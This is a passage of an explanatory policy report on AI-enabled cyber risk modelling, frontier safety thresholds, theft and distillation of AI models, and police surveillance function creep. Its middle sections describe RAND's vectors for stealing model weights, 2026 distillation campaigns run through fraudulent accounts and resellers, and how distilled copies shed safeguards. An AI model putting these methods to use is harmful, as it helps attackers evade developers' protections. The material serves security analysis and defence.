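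Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates from human experts, so the researchers used simulated experts for eight of them. They asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five imaginary specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. Both groups assessed the ninth scenario, ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the factors, the human experts' estimates implied a larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

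With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts reasoned that AI could already help write personal emails and gather information about the recipients. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, and in the models AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

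In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, estimated losses fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues suspect a flaw in the estimates. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of very high losses, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess hardly changes.

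The study may understate the uplift because of this flaw and because the simulated experts generally gave low estimates of quantities. But the models also give attackers full access to the AI's abilities, as if no safeguard worked, and assume that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimated uplift. Murray and colleagues advise against using the numbers for decisions without further validation, and recommend them mainly for comparing risks and finding exactly where experts disagree.

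The study's baseline also limits what a developer can learn from it. The study compares attackers who use AI with attackers who have no useful AI, so it estimates the effect of AI as a whole. A company about to release another model would need to know what attackers can already do with the models available to them.

### GovAI's study of computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses a baseline closer to the one such a company needs. The study, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares a world in which AI improves no further with one in which it gains a specific new ability.

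A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself between computers. The study covers worms that encrypt, corrupt or delete data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that, of the two best-known examples, WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms used what Halstead and Righetti call "elite exploits", programs that take control of widely used software remotely, without anyone clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency had developed these exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Within two months of the leak, attackers had used them in both worms.

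Halstead and Righetti conclude that the need for elite exploits is the main obstacle for would-be worm writers. They therefore ask what would happen if AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. They assume by default that the AI developer has released the model's weights openly and without safeguards.

Unlike SaferAI's formula, theirs concerns the first major attack in a year. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the chance that the class is capable of an attack by the chance that at least one member is willing. They then calculate the chance that at least one class attacks. If one class had a 10% chance of attacking and another a 20% chance, the combined chance would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Adding the two chances would give 30%, because it would double-count the years in which both classes attack. Multiplying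 the 28% by a loss of $10 billion would give an expected loss of $2.8 billion.

The researchers supplemented their own estimates with a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, some with expertise in cybersecurity and others "superforecasters", who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments. In mid-2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters responded. In a second round that winter, 4 experts and 13 superforecasters responded. Participants received a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates, and they could not discuss their answers with each other.

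Respondents estimated both the separate factors and the overall risk. The table gives the median answers to two direct questions about 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, if AI gains the ability | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the baseline chance | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
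| Expected damage from all such worms, if AI gains the ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Multiplying the factors gave a smaller increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide margins of error. That figure covers only the first major attack. It also relies on Halstead and Righetti's own estimates of how much damage a worm would do, because they did not ask respondents about that.

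With so few experts, a handful of different answers could have moved the medians a long way. The researchers recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Both groups expected the ability to increase the risk substantially but disagreed about which attackers would be responsible. The researchers treat the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

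AI progress has since made the scenario more urgent. The median expert had expected the ability in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster in about 2030. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative, and say it is hard to rule out that an open Mythos-level model without safeguards would meet their test.

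Respondents also considered whether different release policies would help. The median respondents thought the risk would be lower than with an open release if the model were kept closed, with safeguards, or if selected defenders got a four-month head start. But answers varied widely, and several people doubted that four months would be long enough to fix so many flaws.

### Would it be better to ask experts directly?

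A company could describe its new model in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage to expect, instead of multiplying factors together. The argument for this is that a good expert will allow for reactions that a fixed formula leaves out. If an attack becomes more profitable, more criminals will attempt it. As losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may intervene. SaferAI's risk models include none of these reactions, because they treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant.

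Experts may agree more readily on narrow questions, but they can still disagree about the overall estimate. If they agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the factors, and a modeller who chooses the formula for them hides that disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. When people answer a broad question, each may be imagining a different attack, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the risk or about what the question means. A single total also doesn't show a defender which step to strengthen. But the researchers concede that multiplying the answers may introduce enough error to cancel the benefit of better answers. They would like to use both methods and check one against the other.

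GovAI's survey is a small example of this, and its results don't clearly favor either side. The direct estimates of baseline damage were $10 billion and $15 billion a year, about ten times what past worms would suggest, and Halstead and Righetti find them implausible. But when the same groups estimated the chance of a $10 billion worm, their baseline answers implied average losses of roughly $1 billion and $2.4 billion, which fits the historical record much better. The questions differed in scope, since one covered every worm in the year and the other only the first major one, but the wording of a direct question still seems to affect the estimates a great deal.

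Nobody has yet compared either method's forecasts of AI-enabled attacks with what later happened, so any preference between them is based mostly on experience in other fields. Using both takes more work, but if their answers differ widely, the company at least learns that something is wrong with the formula or the question.

### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers decide when to add safeguards without calculating expected harm. They publish safety frameworks containing "if-then" rules: if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company must apply certain protections. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold that could trigger such a rule:

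- A *compute threshold* depends on how much computing power the developer used in training. It is the easiest to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger.
- A *capability threshold* depends on what the model can do.
- An *outcome threshold* depends on how far the model would help someone bring about a defined harmful scenario.
- A *risk threshold* depends on the likelihood or severity of the harm. It is the most direct and the hardest to apply reliably.

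Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold for cyber risks because they are a compromise between relevance and ease of measurement. Developers usually set one for a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and another for a model that can conduct an entire attack by itself.

Amazon's threshold is fairly specific. It applies if a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, would get material help from the model in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. The threshold also tests for marginal risk, since the help must go beyond what public research and tools already offer. Amazon still has to decide what counts as "material". Other companies write "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that such subjective terms make the companies' frameworks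 difficult to compare.

Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds apply to the source of the risk rather than the risk itself. Two voice-cloning services might produce equally convincing copies, but if only one checks that the speaker has agreed, the other would probably lead to far more fraud. A company that measures only capability also can't tell how much harm its safeguards prevent, or whether they are sufficient.

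American aviation rules set a risk threshold by requiring failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable record for calculating such a rate, and they can test a model's abilities before release more easily than they can estimate how many criminals will use it. Since SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its own numbers yet, relying on capability thresholds is defensible for now, though a model that falls below them is not necessarily harmless.

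The thresholds also reflect choices about which harms and which attackers to focus on. Most concentrate on low-skilled attackers, although there was no consistent sign in SaferAI's models that these attackers gain the most. Most also concern severe attacks, so thousands of separate $4,000 frauds might never trigger them. Meta's framework is an exception because it includes an outcome threshold for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams.

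Current rules leave much of this to developers. According to Halstead and Righetti, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies that build the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. The companies largely decide what these frameworks contain.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to test for and reduce those risks. The accompanying Code of Practice names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Murray and colleagues, who cite the Code for its emphasis on systematic risk modelling, designed their method to cover all four.

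Halstead and Righetti cite draft guidance on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), along with the frameworks of OpenAI and Meta, to support measuring the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. Each developer still has to decide which existing technology to compare its model with.

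## Theft and copying of models

A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. Someone who steals the company's model, or trains an imitation of it, can ignore the framework, and how much protection remains depends on what they took.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen account or key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief obtains | The whole model, to run and alter at will | Answers that teach another model some of the same abilities | Use of the model at someone else's expense |
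| Do the developer's safeguards apply? | No, the thief can remove them | Only while the copier collects answers | Yes |
| Can the developer monitor use? | No | Only while the copier collects answers | Yes, but the traffic appears to come from the victim |
| Can the developer end it? | No | It can close accounts but not take back answers | Yes, by cancelling the key |

Stolen weights are the most serious loss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that a thief gets a copy with no constraints without having to do the research behind it, whereas a user who tricks a model with prompts gets only temporary unsafe behaviour. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated in 2024 that running such a model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language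 models process.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher", yields less than stealing the model itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a copier can use distillation to speed up or skip some stages of training but cannot take a whole model that way.

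A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied answers contain little about either. The copier may also add different restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes accounts at the Chinese company DeepSeek that asked Claude for "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such topics.

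Requests made with a stolen key still go through the developer's servers, but this does not guarantee a quick response to misuse. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

### RAND's 38 ways to steal a model

Later work on the theft of model weights mostly builds on RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

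RAND groups the attack vectors into nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, undermining the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The list also includes a military takeover of the site, and distillation, because RAND set out to cover mimicry as well as theft.

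The experts rated how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, against a technology company with ordinary defences. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them. RAND also warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security won't help much if an employee with access takes a bribe.

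RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2) | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
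| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights outside production, eight independent layers |

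Some of these measures exploit the size of the weights. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so limiting outgoing data can slow a theft. Moving two terabytes at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and seriously obstruct legitimate work.

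The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what was possible at the top of the scale. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The upper levels are therefore informed proposals, and nobody has shown that adopting them would make a company safe.

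### Which levels do developers meet?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop a determined state. An earlier talk by a former Anthropic security employee, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of them at SL2 or SL3 and suggested that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Security may have improved since the talk, but RAND itself says it is difficult and even controversial to judge whether an actual system meets a level.

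Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting their model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's standard, which covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against states that target it specifically. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critic's comparison of company plans, credits Anthropic as the only developer to state that aim, but finds the aim not credible without a more detailed plan. Google DeepMind planned only up to SL4.

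Companies have a reason to stop short of SL4, which, according to RAND, requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower security levels. The company makes those sacrifices, but the public would suffer much of the harm if a state or criminal group misused a stolen model. A developer racing its competitors may therefore choose a level of security that protects its revenue but not the public.

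### Known thefts and insider cases

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, and considers at least one of these leaks the permanent loss of a leading model.

Thieves have more often taken knowledge and data:

- In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology.
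- In January 2026, a jury verdict made Linwei Ding the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. While working at Google in 2022 and 2023, Ding took large amounts of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips.
- In April 2026, hackers seized four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

In October 2026, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reported that a court kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". No court has convicted the engineer.

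*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. This was closer to account theft than model theft, because the group relied on access that Anthropic had granted and could withdraw.

Research ideas are harder to guard than model weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways they can get out. The ideas can also be valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a few years' worth of these improvements could save a great deal of money.

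The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has occurred. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Someone can copy a model without its weights by using its output to train another model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model's output. The stronger model can write new practice problems and solutions, supply step-by-step reasoning for the student model to imitate, remove errors from training data, and grade the student's work. Grading is especially valuable on difficult tasks because only a capable model can do it well,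 for example when judging whether a large program still works after someone has translated it into another programming language.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it named more companies and reported much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
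|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

The counts cover different periods and activities, so they are a poor guide to who gained most. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models and had Claude help build the systems it uses to develop them.

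Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. In February, it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't examine most of the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI has made similar accusations, and Google has described similar activity without naming those responsible.

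Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that on 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. According to MeriTalk, the targets included OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude.

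The accused companies have said little publicly. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and it included no reply from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Xiaomi. The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, but did not address the evidence against any particular company.

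### Why resellers collect transcripts

Customers who buy access to a model can use its answers to train another model. A solution to a programming problem, for example, can help teach that model to solve similar problems. Securing the original model's weights doesn't prevent this, because the copier needs only the answers. A developer can make the answers less useful for training, for instance by summarising the model's reasoning instead of showing it in full, but honest customers then see less of the reasoning too.

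Regional bans also create a business in reselling access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, citing national security reasons, so people there who want the model turn to resellers. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. In a hypothetical case, a reseller that pays $100 for access, charges its customers $90 and sells the transcripts for $30 makes a $20 profit while undercutting the official price. Resellers who use stolen cards or keys can charge even less.

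Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from outside vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reseller that offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the business to collect training data. This is plausible, since a company that only wanted to profit from reselling would have little reason to leave out its own models.

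Some developers used their own customers in a similar way. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude, and Anthropic suspects that the company offered a free trial of a new model partly to gather them.

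Forwarding the requests put customers at risk. One DeepSeek customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and the forwarded requests exposed working passwords for a government database to an American company. The customer would probably not have agreed to this.

Resellers also make other misuse harder to trace. Anthropic found that one customer had used a reseller account to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history revealed little about the applicant.

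This does not prove that the ban increases distillation. Without the ban, Chinese developers could buy access openly and collect as many answers as they could afford, although the model's developer could identify them more easily. The ban raises their costs and makes them hide, but it also supports a market in other people's conversations. Nobody has published an estimate of which effect is larger.

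### How much does a copier gain?

Distillation is a standard technique. Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, OpenAI has offered customers tools for it, and academics use it in research. Anthropic defines a distillation campaign as illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. Toner describes the companies' complaint as one about a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter.

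The argument for treating distillation as a security threat is that a copier can acquire abilities quickly and pass them on. CNAS argues that distillation helps Chinese developers get around American restrictions on advanced chips, because some of the computing takes place on American machines. Once one developer has trained a better model, others in China can distil from it. CNAS also notes that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system built on DeepSeek's models. This shows that the military uses such models, but not how much of their ability came from distillation.

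CNAS explains why that share is hard to measure. An analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied material, but has neither the Chinese developers' models nor their data, and training runs of this size cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be easier to distil, but their developers may also have focused on those subjects because they are profitable.

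The number of exchanges can mislead too. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. A third of this would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its R1 model, whereas CNAS says it would be orders of magnitude more. DeepSeek had only about one per cent of the exchanges. If they were of average length, its share was roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it is thought to have used for that one stage.

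The same may not be true of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, which would contain between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens at the same average length. Anthropic's research also found that distillation can improve a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

CNAS argues that running the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't helping. The companies' decision to run them is good evidence that they expect to gain, but weak evidence of how much, since answers may be worth collecting even if they save only a few months. CyberScoop reports that American officials, in their September advisory, treat distillation as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up, and that their scientists are innovative. The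 much larger campaigns reported since then strengthen the officials' case but don't refute hers, because a larger campaign doesn't necessarily bring a larger benefit.

### What the proposed US measures would cost

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation and promised to help American companies defend themselves. A day earlier, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came shortly before a planned presidential trip to Beijing to seek economic concessions. Officials therefore had to weigh any penalty against other goals.

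Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that copying currently brings large benefits at almost no risk, and that technical defences alone can't change this. It proposes that the US government increase pressure in three phases. The government would start by restricting exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It would then use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies from supplying them with computing for training, and to sanction individuals and resellers involved in the distillation campaigns. If the three AI companies still didn't stop, the government would block them from dealing with American businesses altogether.

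The proposal acknowledges serious drawbacks. The later phases would disrupt businesses and governments that already use Chinese AI, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the United States lacks adequate alternatives. U.S. export restrictions may also be easy to avoid, since some Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of earlier listings. Critics can also object that American developers trained their own models on data scraped from the internet, perhaps unlawfully in some cases. Using stolen payment cards is clearly worse than reading public web pages, but the objection is stronger against the claim that a company owns whatever others learn from its output.

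The case for sanctions depends heavily on how much the copiers gain, which nobody can yet measure. Toner favours steps that would be useful even if the gain is small, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor for all kinds of misuse. She warns that stricter controls can also flag legitimate customers and divert resources from other threats, including hackers and insiders.

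A copier can spread requests across several developers and cloud companies, so that each sees only part of the campaign. Sharing intelligence could help these companies detect the copying, but it could also reduce their customers' privacy. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it will not share their inputs or the models' answers with the companies that make the models. CNAS points out that this promise may prevent a developer from detecting distillation, but it also protects hospitals or law firms that chose the service for its privacy.

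## Surveillance systems: how a tool for one purpose comes to serve another

Function creep is the spread of a tool or dataset from its original purpose to others. For example, a police department may buy a surveillance system for a purpose that most residents accept, and its own officers, or agencies it shares data with, may later use it for something residents never agreed to. Profiling outside attackers does little to prevent this, because the people responsible have legitimate accounts and often believe they are doing their jobs.

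It tends to happen in four steps:

1. An organisation collects data for a narrow purpose, such as finding stolen cars.
2. Searching the data becomes cheap, so people search it for less serious reasons.
3. The organisation shares access with others, who have different aims and answer to different laws.
4. Checks on each search weaken, because nobody has time to review thousands of them.

Cheap searching also undermines older legal safeguards. When following a car took a team of officers, the expense limited how many people the police could follow, so the law could let them decide whom to follow. When tracking becomes cheap, the same law permits far more surveillance. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires police to get a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history. The majority observed that tracking phones is "remarkably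 easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with traditional methods.

### Licence-plate readers

A licence-plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate to text, and stores it with the time and place. The largest American supplier, Flock Safety, started in 2017 by selling cameras to neighbourhoods that wanted to catch burglars and car thieves. According to TechSpot's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras to track women* (2026), Flock's network now logs billions of plates a month. Police departments can share their camera records, so an officer in one town can search for a car across much of the country.

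In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, and that an officer had entered her abortion as the reason for the search. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Whichever account is right, the search covered cameras in states where abortion is legal, and the towns that had installed them had no say.

Officers have also used the cameras for personal purposes. *Officers accused of turning Flock network into a women-stalking tool* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) cites police and court records in which at least 50 American officers are accused of or charged with tracking women they knew. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents, including romantic stalking, wrongful stops, and use by people outside law enforcement.

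New cases continue to appear. An officer in Alpharetta, Georgia, ran 85 searches to track two colleagues, one of them a former romantic interest, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA (*85 Searches*, 2026). In November, the site reported that North Little Rock, Arkansas, had dismissed a sergeant for personal use of license plate data (*Officer Fired for Misusing Flock Cameras*, 2026). In December, it reported that two officers in southern Illinois faced charges (*When the Watchers Get Watched*, 2026).

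These totals are small compared with the number of officers with access, and some of the accusations may prove false. The sources are also not neutral, since DeFlock campaigns against the cameras and the Institute for Justice, which publishes Ingraham's database, has sued over them. But the totals include only misuse that somebody noticed, and the usual check, which requires officers to enter a reason for each search, is easy to defeat. *The Wichita Eagle* reported in 2024 that the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend and her new partner 228 times in about four months, entering reasons such as a missing child.

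Audits could catch much of this. If a department reviewed a random 1% of searches, it would have a 57% chance of picking at least one of the Alpharetta officer's 85 searches, since 1 − 0.99⁸⁵ is about 0.57. For the Kansas chief's 228 searches, the chance would be about 90%. The reviewer would still have to recognise the search as improper, which means checking the stated reason against a real case file. An audit of this size would probably miss someone who looked up an ex-wife only once.

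An internal audit is much less useful when the department approves of the new purpose. In August 2025, the Illinois secretary of state announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois plate data, although state law forbids sharing it for immigration enforcement. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. It had already begun to block some searches whose stated reason mentioned immigration or abortion, but an officer can get around such a filter by entering a different reason.

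American courts have mostly left these limits to legislators and companies. In January 2026, a federal judge in Virginia ruled in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* that the city's Flock cameras did not violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, because they did not record enough of a driver's movements. By that reasoning, a denser network could become unlawful, but no single new camera would obviously make it so.

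### Face recognition

Face recognition can turn an existing collection of photographs into a police database. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) estimated that American police could search the faces of 117 million adults, about half of the adult population, largely because many states had opened their driving-licence photos to such searches. Those photos had been taken to show who was allowed to drive. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, copied billions of pictures from social media and other websites.

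Checks on the use of Clearview are weak, as they are for plate readers. In 2024, an officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after the department found that he had used Clearview for personal searches. According to Ars Technica, he had entered real case numbers to make the searches look legitimate. The department noticed because he was running far more searches than his workload could explain.

Rules that limit a search to serious crimes can also fail when the technology changes. A 2022 ordinance in New Orleans let police use face recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning faces in the street and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The police had paused the alerts shortly before the report was published.

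In the British case *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The ruling did not ban the technology, and British forces have since expanded their use of it.

### The public-safety case

These systems do solve serious crimes. After the shooting at Brown University in December 2025, a witness described a suspicious car, and police in Providence, Rhode Island, used the city's Flock cameras to find it and identify the driver. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned.

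The evidence that plate readers prevent crime is weaker. In a randomised trial in two Virginia jurisdictions, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2011) found that patrols with plate readers did not deter crime in hot spots. That trial used only a few patrol cars, so it is weak evidence about today's dense networks of fixed cameras. Arrest totals don't settle the question either, since police would have made some of those arrests without the readers.

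How much data police need depends on the task. A camera can alert them to a stolen car by checking each plate against a list and then deleting the plate record. New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate records within three minutes. The Providence investigators needed stored records of where a car had been, which police would have already deleted under a three-minute limit. A rule requiring a specific crime and an open case for every historical search would not have stopped the investigators, who had both, but it would have made the Kansas chief's 228 searches much harder.

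### The feedback loop in predictive policing

Police departments record crimes to document complaints and arrests. Predictive policing uses these records to predict where crime will happen next. This creates a problem because the records also depend on where the police have been. If police patrol a district because of its past record and find an offence there, that offence becomes a reason to patrol the district again.

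*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) describes this with a simple model. Two districts, A and B, have *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> recorded crimes. The software sends each patrol to A with probability

**p = *n*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>)**

and otherwise to B. A patrol finds a crime with probability λ<sub>A</sub> in A or λ<sub>B</sub> in B, and each discovery adds one to that district's record. On average, then, each patrol adds *p*λ<sub>A</sub> to A's record and (1 − *p*)λ<sub>B</sub> to B's.

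Suppose the two districts have equal crime, and a patrol in either one finds an offence half the time. District A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40, only because police used to patrol A more often. The department makes 100 patrols a month. The table shows A's average share of all recorded crime under different rules for using the records.

| Rule | Start | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months |
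|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide patrols in proportion to records | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Send every patrol to the district with more records | 60% | 73.3% | 88.6% | 93.3% |
| Divide in proportion, but correct for extra patrols | 60% | 58.1% | 54.5% | 52.9% |

On average, the proportional rule never reduces the old bias, however much data the police collect. Sending every patrol to the top district makes the bias much worse. The proportional rule also fails when the districts' crime rates really differ. If patrols find crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, a fair split would give A about 52% of patrols, but Ensign and colleagues proved that A's share would keep rising towards 100%.

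The correction gives less weight to discoveries in the district that gets more patrols. Whenever a patrol finds a crime, the software picks an old record at random and adds the new one only if the old one comes from the other district. At the start of the example, this keeps 40% of the discoveries in A and 60% of those in B, which exactly cancels the effect of A's extra patrols.

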